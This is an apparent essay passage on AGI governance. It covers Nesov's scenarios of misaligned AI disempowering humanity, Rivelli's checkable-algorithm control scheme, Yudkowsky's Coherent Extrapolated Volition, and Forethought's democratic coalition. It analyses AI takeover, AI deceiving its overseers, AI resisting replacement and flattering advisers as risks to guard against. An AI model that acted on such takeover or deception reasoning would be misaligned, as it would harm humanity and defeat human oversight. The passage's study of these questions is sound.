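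People would lose nearly everything beyond their share. Nesov uses an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose the machines gave humanity one galaxy of 100 billion stars and kept the rest. Eight billion people could have 12 stars each. This would be post-scarcity by any ordinary standard, but people could never grow into minds as powerful as those in charge, and their civilisation would run out of energy sooner than it might have done.

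Nesov puts the chance of extinction at perhaps 20 per cent, the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe at 2 per cent, and the chance of a future that seriously conflicts with what people would want, even within their limited share, at 1 per cent. If these outcomes don't overlap, that leaves about 77 per cent for a future in which humans are disempowered but live decent lives. He offers the figures tentatively and does not derive them from a model.

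One commenter calls disempowerment with survival a fragile equilibrium. If the machines valued people slightly less, they would let them die and use the resources for something else, and if they valued people slightly more, they might share power. The outcome would then need a level of concern between the two, and it isn't obvious why this should be the most common result. Nesov's best answer is that the range may be wide, since keeping humanity alive takes a tiny fraction of the resources that sharing power would.

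Another commenter repeats an analogy from Yudkowsky. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to keep the Earth lit. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, equivalent to about $90 of a $200 billion fortune. Billionaires could easily give you $90 but don't. Nesov replies that a billionaire faces far more requests than he could grant, while humanity would be a single, very noticeable cause. That is reasonable, but it assumes the machines notice such causes, which is the point in dispute.

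The human record is mixed as well. People drove many species extinct and destroyed whole societies when it was convenient, but they now spend some money protecting what is left. If AI systems spent a similar fraction of their far greater resources on humans, that would be enough to keep people alive. But the AI systems would decide how much to spend, as people now do for protected species.

The most worrying reply is that an AI in a hurry to expand might want the Earth's surface before it had built anywhere else for people to live. Nesov answers that it could store everyone's minds digitally and restore them later. He adds that a very stingy AI could rebuild humanity from genetic data and the contents of the internet. He admits that this last option would kill everyone now living, which makes "humanity survives" a much weaker promise than most readers would assume.

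Nesov agrees that his argument fails without a minimum of alignment, so it is best read as an argument about what happens when the first assumption is partly true. A small amount of concern for people might be enough to give them an abundant life, but probably not the ability to change it.

### Algorithms that people can check

Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, would prefer not to let AGI govern at all. He begins *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (2025) by pointing out that surgeons and pilots use checklists because people are unreliable, yet some futurists want to hand the same critical work to language models, which are unreliable too. A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it may give different answers to the same question.

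In his alternative, which he calls mediated control, AGI writes algorithms, and the algorithms govern. To divide river water among a country's farms, for example, AGI would propose several programs, engineers would test them, and parliament or voters in a referendum would choose one. An ordinary computer would then run the program, which always gives the same result for the same figures. If farmers complained, engineers could find the rule responsible and parliament could change it.

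Rivelli wants AGI to write programs in separate parts that people can test individually, and to explain the purpose of each part. For the most critical parts, engineers would use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. They would also keep monitoring the program after it went into use. Fixed rules do not guarantee predictable results, because some very simple programs behave in ways nobody can predict without running them.

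The plan would help with the third and fourth assumptions. People find it easier to inspect a program than a mind, and a program for sharing water has no reason to resist replacement. Fixed rules probably matter less here than Rivelli suggests. Developers could make a language model give the same answer every time, but its reasoning would still be obscure. The program helps because it is small and clear enough for somebody to check.

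Human control over the system may be hard to preserve. Rivelli hopes AGI will write programs far more complex than people could, and admits that proving such programs correct may be impractical. If the programs became nearly too complicated to understand, he would let experts ask the AGI to explain them. The experts would then be relying on the system they were supposed to be checking. Even a proof would show only that a program matches its specification. If the specification for a water supply omitted the villages downstream, a program could meet it and still leave them without water.

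Rivelli says that no framework can guarantee safety from an advanced AI that sets out to deceive people. To reduce the risk, he would restrict its work to designing algorithms and train it mainly on science and engineering, with little material about manipulation and politics. An AI trained this way might not be good at designing rules for human societies.

He also considers the objection that fixed rules are too rigid for problems such as climate change or the world economy. Running a whole civilisation, unlike dividing water, is not a problem people can describe in advance. A country that waited for a vote on each program would move more slowly than one that let AGI decide, and might come under pressure to give up the checks. Mediated control therefore looks most promising for services that change slowly and in which mistakes would do serious harm. It would be slower than the original scenario,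 which is attractive for its speed, and it would leave the fifth assumption unchanged, since somebody still has to choose the programs.

### Multiplying the assumptions

The five assumptions can be combined into a single probability, as with the five stages of the scenario. If each has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is again about 33 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 77 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 90 per cent, each assumption would need a chance of about 98 per cent. A plan that depends on several things going right therefore needs each to be much more reliable than most people would think necessary.

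The words "given that the earlier ones hold" matter a great deal. Suppose developers are equally likely to be careful or careless, and each assumption has a 98 per cent chance of holding if they are careful and a 62 per cent chance if they are careless. The average for each assumption is 80 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is about 50 per cent, because success with the first is evidence that the developers are careful and will succeed with the rest. Multiplying the averages would give 33 per cent, which is too pessimistic.

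Things could still go well if the five assumptions did not all hold, so it is a more serious mistake to read the other 67 per cent as the chance of disaster. An AI that uses its own benevolent judgement might provide for everyone as long as the first two assumptions held, even if nobody could correct it afterwards. At 80 per cent each, the chance that both hold is 64 per cent. Good results could also come from mediated control, from an international agreement to stop before anyone captured anything, or from the slow growth Keynes expected. If these other routes gave a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome whenever the five assumptions did not all hold, the total chance of a good outcome would be about 60 per cent.

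The number of assumptions is also partly a matter of choice. Someone who divided the same plan into ten conditions and gave each 80 per cent would get 11 per cent for the whole plan, without having learned anything new about AI. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own argument, and that blocking one path lowers the overall risk only if the catastrophe can't happen another way. For good outcomes, a low figure for the five assumptions is therefore a reason to look for plans that need fewer of them.

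## Which human ends would be served, and who would decide

Even if an AI does what its directors ask, and they want to use it for everyone's good, they still have to decide which human ends it should serve. People want comfort, freedom, status, meaning and influence, and they disagree about which matters most. A mother may want her son to be safe while he wants to climb mountains. More wealth would not settle their disagreement, and no amount of it could satisfy everyone who wants to be richer than their neighbours.

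*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging AI by whether people's lives go well in several respects at once. It draws on an existing measure that covers happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, the last of which counts only as a means to the other five.

A single total would hide large differences between lives. Suppose two people rate six parts of their lives out of ten. One gives every part a seven. The other gives ten to happiness, health and money, but four to meaning, character and relationships. Both totals are 42, so an AI that maximised the total would have no reason to prefer one life to the other. Ruan and colleagues would not let gains in one part make up for unacceptable losses in another. They want a democratic process to decide which losses are unacceptable and how much each part counts, and they do not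 think their measure is ready to serve as an AI's goal.

It is hard to see how billions of people could choose together which ends an AGI should serve. One proposal is for an AI to work out what they would want if they understood more. Another is for governments to vote.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should predict what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B would go against his decision but respect his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

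To extrapolate a volition is to predict it for a changed version of the person. The AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed, and ask what they would want after four changes:

1. They know more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
2. They think faster and better, so they find solutions they would otherwise have missed.
3. They are closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, and tells himself that he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
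4. They have spent longer growing up together. People form their values partly by arguing with and learning from one another, so the AI has to predict that too.

Such predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust them. "Spread" is high when a person might end up wanting any of several things. "Muddle" is high when their wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other predicted wishes, and might never understand the most distant ones.

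The AI would then look for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong disagreement from others. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but an invented score shows how this might happen. Suppose 60 people in every hundred support a plan with a strength of 1, and the AI halves their total score to 30 because their preferences are muddled. If ten others oppose the plan with a strength of 4, opposition comes to 40 and the plan fails.

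He wanted it to be easier to stop something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Within days of drafting these rules, he worried that they might make it too hard for humanity to agree on better ones, and he no longer wanted them to bind the AI from the start.

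Where people's wishes depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI would leave the options open. If it found no coherent wish at all, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the failure was visible and did no harm. The programmers could try another reasonable way of working out what humanity wants, such as predicting further ahead, but could not force an agreement that did not exist.

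Yudkowsky hoped that much of the conflict would disappear, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, whereas the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King extends to everyone and so adds up. This argument works for two hostile groups of similar size, but much less well for a small minority that most other people dislike, because then the hostility adds up too.

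His 2001 plan described a particular world run by a Sysop. The new proposal covered only how to begin. Humanity's extrapolated volition might lead to a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He guessed that it would provide emergency help to civilisation and set a few background rules simple enough for everyone to learn, rather than manage people's lives. As people became wiser, their ordinary votes would come closer to their volitions, until they could govern by voting directly.

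### Yudkowsky's doubts and other objections

Yudkowsky himself raised the most disturbing possibility. If only 20 per cent of people turned out, on reflection, to care about being kind, the other 80 per cent might agree, at no loss to themselves, to let anyone do as they liked with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. They might also exclude the kinder minority from future decisions. He called this "a real possibility". In 2001, preventing this kind of torture had been one of his main reasons for wanting a Sysop.

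He could have ruled it out by writing a list of rights into the AI, but he refused. If he wrote down ten rights, he said, he would get at least three of them wrong, and setting them in advance would amount to taking over the world. To test this view, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever and careful enough to build a superintelligence that obeyed them. He would want them to consult the whole of humanity, including the people they thought wicked, rather than write in their own principles, and he concluded that he should do the same.

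A correspondent asked why the AI should not follow each person's volition separately, which would prevent a majority from imposing anything on a minority. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process could later decide to give everyone a separate sphere, but people in separate spheres could never vote to become a collective, so a mistake in the spheres' design would last forever. He also worried that an AI serving only a baby's own volition might turn it into something strange, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. Both points count in favour of starting with a collective decision. But a collective decision would not protect the minority, because the majority could refuse to grant separate spheres.

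He considered one safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But any good future is likely to contain something shocking. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad that slavery had ended and appalled by marriages between black and white people. A judge appalled by the outcome would therefore risk blocking moral progress by saying no or approving a disaster by saying yes. The programmers could also switch the AI off and try again, but he thought they should have about three attempts at most, because if they kept trying until they liked the answer, they would be choosing it themselves.

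The AI's answer would be hard to check, because nobody can meet the wiser humanity whose wishes the AI is supposed to have predicted, whereas Fred can open box B and see the diamond. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different results, each of which would look right under its own definition. He was also unsure whether an AI could model people in enough detail without creating new conscious people inside the model. He warned readers that he might drop the idea in 2005.

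The choice of whose wishes to extrapolate would also matter a great deal. He would begin with the people alive at the time and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees would have no say in that decision unless enough humans cared about them.

Despite these problems, the proposal accounts for the danger that the people who write an AI's goals may be as wrong about morality as slave owners were. Most plans ignore this danger. But the proposal also makes the whole outcome depend on a prediction that only the AI could make.

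### A government of democracies

Forethought would leave the choice to existing governments. Its recommendations are based on the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. It holds these recommendations weakly, and claims only that this possibility makes them more attractive.

Forethought would rather have governments than a company lead the project to build AGI. Company boards weren't designed to hold political power, and a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. If a government hurriedly seized a company's project, the project might have no foreign partners. Forethought wants several countries to share control, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

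The partners would be democracies, each with a fixed share of the votes. Equal votes for every country would give a citizen of Iceland more than 800 times the voting power of a citizen of the United States. If votes were instead proportional to current population, a country might gain votes after AGI by very quickly increasing its population with artificial wombs or digital citizens. Suppose one country has 300 million people and 75 per cent of the votes, and another has 100 million people and 25 per cent. If the smaller country grew to 900 million, it would take control under proportional voting. Fixed shares would prevent this, but each of its citizens would then have only a ninth of the voting power of a citizen of the other country. Forethought acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it.

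The arrangement would be temporary. The coalition would promise to renegotiate it after a set number of years, when its members had thought longer about how to govern the world and had AI to help them. Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites, also began under an interim agreement that its members later renegotiated. The plan is weakest when the agreement expires, because a member that had benefited from it could delay the new talks, and there might be no outside power able to force them to happen.

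Countries outside the coalition would get a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. This should make them less likely to attack the project or steal its work. But the assurances would be hard to make credible, since the coalition would be strong enough to break them. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, so their citizens would receive benefits without a say in the project.

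### Would a hundred million people be enough?

Leaving out most of humanity needs a good defence. Forethought thinks a worldwide democratic project is unlikely because the United States would have to give up so much power, and that pushing for one might lead the country to go ahead alone. The argument it considers most controversial is that including every country might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a 24-country survey it cites, 64 per cent of people approved of their own country being run by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. If people voted as they answered, supporters of such rule would be a minority in the coalition but might be a majority worldwide. However, the survey asked about people's own countries, and someone who supports military rule at home may not want a foreign general to rule the world.

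Forethought also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity would come from moving from one ruler to a democracy, and little from then including everyone else. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say increases the number of decision-makers by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

This way of counting treats replacing a dictator with a committee of ten generals as just as large a gain as going from 800 million people with a say to eight billion, because both changes multiply the number by ten. The second change gives another 7.2 billion people a say, and few of them would think the two equally important.

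The argument is stronger if the aim is only to make sure that most moral views are represented. A random sample of a few thousand people would probably include nearly every common view, and adding millions more would change little. But then the coalition's size matters far less than whether its members resemble the rest of the world. The citizens of rich democracies are not a random sample, so however many of them took part, they might overlook something that almost everyone elsewhere cares about.

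Votes also protect people's interests. A voter in Denmark may hold all the same moral views as a farmer in a country outside the coalition, but has no particular reason to defend her land. Forethought replies that most of those affected would have no vote under either system, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That is true, but it hardly justifies excluding the farmer, who is alive and could vote.

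Forethought is probably still right that moving away from a single ruler matters most. The better reason is that democracies can remove bad leaders, while a dictator with a superintelligence might rule forever. A coalition would keep this advantage whether it had fifty million voters or five hundred million, as long as elections still decided who was in charge.

### The "pretty good" bargain

Even a fair vote might produce a disappointing future. In one thought experiment, somebody offers humanity's leaders an earthly utopia in which civilisation lasts ten billion years and almost everyone's life is better than the best life anyone has lived so far. In return, humanity must never use resources from outside the Solar System. The thought experiment's author, who no longer endorses it, claimed that most leaders and most other people would accept at once, although wiser versions of them might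 regard accepting as the worst mistake in history.

Whether it would be a catastrophe depends largely on how the number of good lives affects the value of a future. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years, the utopia would contain about 800 quadrillion wonderful lives. But Nesov used an estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, and one star in a million could support such a civilisation, there could be 400 trillion of them.

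Total utilitarians, who add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, would see the bargain as a loss of nearly all the value the future could have had, leaving the earthly utopia much closer in value to extinction than to what was possible. By their arithmetic, they should turn it down even for a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the reachable galaxies, because that chance is worth 400,000 earthly utopias on average. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the arithmetic rather than to refuse the bargain.

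According to several other views, there is no catastrophe. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have lost nothing. Average utilitarians care about how good lives are on average, so more lives of the same quality would add nothing. Those who think everyone should have enough would be content, because everyone would have enough. People who worry most about suffering might prefer the bargain, because many torturers could go undetected in a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies.

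People on almost any side have reason to hesitate over a promise never to leave. Leaders who took the offer would be deciding for people born millions of years later, some of whom might badly want to leave. Promising to stay for a thousand years would mean giving up much less and could still give people time to think.

A compromise may also be possible, because many of these wishes concern different places. Someone who wants to raise a family near her parents cares about one town on Earth and hardly at all about distant galaxies, while a total utilitarian cares about those galaxies because they contain nearly all the resources. Each could have almost everything they wanted if people kept the Earth for ordinary human life and used the rest of space for other purposes. But whoever controlled the division would have to respect it, and it would not satisfy some groups, who would want to stop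 certain things from happening anywhere.

### Purpose without work

People in the earthly utopia are supposed to have meaningful projects, but it is not obvious what those would be if machines did everything better. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In the milder case, nobody needs a job, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In the deeper case, those reasons weaken too, because a pill could keep a man fit, a device could teach him Greek in an afternoon, and a robot might look after his daughter better than he does.

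People already do many things that machines could do more efficiently. Climbers walk up mountains that have cable cars, and chess players enjoy the game although computers can beat all of them. Bostrom considers invented purposes like these, along with pleasure, rich experience, and the claims people have on one another. Those claims may last longest, because only a particular person can meet them. A woman who asks her brother to sing at her wedding wants him to do it even if someone else would sing better. If he has promised to learn the song himself, a device that taught him instantly might spoil the gift.

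Some people would miss being needed in more practical ways. A surgeon who has spent thirty years saving lives may not find that a weekly tennis match replaces that work. The "nervous breakdown" Keynes feared could be worst for the first generation, who chose their careers before machines took over. Their grandchildren might find it odd to want to be needed by strangers, just as people now find it odd to want to be needed at the harvest.

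A powerful AI could also remove the problem by changing people. Suppose a treatment makes the retired surgeon perfectly happy to do nothing. It has succeeded by the wishes he has afterwards, but it has overridden him if he had said beforehand that he would rather be unhappy than lose his ambition. Yudkowsky's proposal handles this case better than a simple instruction to make people happy, because it takes into account which changes to themselves people would want. It could still go wrong if the surgeon's extrapolated self approved of the treatment for reasons his present self would reject.

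### Does abundance without influence serve human ends?

A more pessimistic argument is that control is itself one of humanity's ends. People try to survive, gather resources, use them well and get better at all three, and much of history has been an effort to control hunger, disease and death. If the argument is right, handing civilisation to a superintelligence would go against what people want, however kindly it treated them.

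But survival, resources and new methods help with almost any goal, as Omohundro pointed out about AI, so people's pursuit of them is little evidence of what people want for its own sake. For example, a farmer who builds a dam may only want a dry field, and would be just as pleased if someone else controlled the river and kept it off his land.

Most people already have very little influence over civilisation. One voter among a hundred million almost never decides an election, and many people live under governments they cannot vote out. An individual would therefore lose little by giving up their share of power, but voters as a whole would lose the ability to remove a government that stops providing for them. People who accept abundance in exchange for that ability have to trust that whoever provides the abundance will never change.

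Suppose a city's unelected rulers meet every resident's material needs, and the residents would have elected them anyway. If only pleasant experience matters, the residents have lost nothing by not having a vote. If what matters is people getting what they want, the loss depends on how many residents want a say. If governing oneself is good in itself, they have lost something even though every policy is the one they would have chosen.

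Measures of well-being may miss this loss. Ruan and colleagues describe agency as part of flourishing, but the six-part measure they draw on does not include it. People with excellent health and close families might score very well even if they had no power to change anything.

Under Yudkowsky's plan, the AI would act on its predictions of what people would want. He thought this would avoid handing humanity's destiny to "an external god", since the wishes would be people's own. But if a person's future self would be horrified by something he voted for, that prediction could outweigh his vote. Until people had become wise enough to vote directly, the AI could therefore give limited weight to what they said they wanted.

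A right to leave might give people some influence without requiring everyone to agree. If the residents of the city could move to another one, its rulers would have a reason to listen to them. But someone stronger than the rulers would have to stop them from closing the gates. The right would also give residents little influence if every other city had the same rulers.

Abundance would serve many human ends even if people had no influence over how civilisation was run, and for someone who is hungry or ill now it might serve the most urgent ones. But many people value that influence for its own sake, and without it all their other ends would depend on somebody else's goodwill. This objection is much weaker if people chose the arrangement freely and can still undo it.

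### Which decisions can wait

Nobody has to settle all of this before building a superintelligence, and an aligned one might give much better advice on ethics and government than people have now. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, waiting for that advice is reasonable if a problem will arise only after superintelligence can help with it, no opportunity to deal with it will disappear first, and early work would not greatly improve the help people get.

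Some work, such as searching by hand for new drugs, may be able to wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, today's search will help only until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also put off most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that shapes people's preferences.

Preventing a few people from seizing power cannot wait until superintelligence is available to help, because they could succeed with less capable AI and would then control the superintelligence. Some other opportunities to influence the outcome also close early. Politicians and chief executives often hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may take office well before it. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for them, but will lose most of that power once AI does their jobs.

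Rules made now may also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements around 2027. Decisions about asteroid mining rights could set precedents for the ownership of stars.

Early work can also change the advice an AI gives. A superintelligent adviser could flatter a president and help her defeat her rivals, or it could question her views and refuse to help with purely selfish plans. Its developers would influence how it behaved when they wrote its instructions. If they told it to obey both the American constitution and the president, they would also need to specify what it should do if an order might be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses. Officials would have to be willing to listen, too. Leaders often choose human advisers for their loyalty, and they might ignore a machine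 that told them something unwelcome.

Applied to the disputes over human ends, the test gives roughly these answers:

| Decision | When to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the first AGI project | Before superintelligence | Whoever controls the project also controls the advice |
| What the AI does when its instructions conflict | Before superintelligence | The first conflict could come during an attempt to seize power |
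| How a coalition divides its votes | A temporary answer before, a lasting one after | Members need some rule to begin with, and can revise it if they have agreed to |
| How people find purpose without work | Mostly after | People can try different ways of living and change their minds |
| What to do with other star systems | After, if nobody settles them first | The choice could be irreversible, and little is lost by a short delay |

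Some of these delays would need strict enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, a temporary version of the "pretty good" bargain. It would keep the question open only if every country and company complied, because a single probe that could copy itself at each star it reached might largely determine the outcome before anyone had asked for advice.
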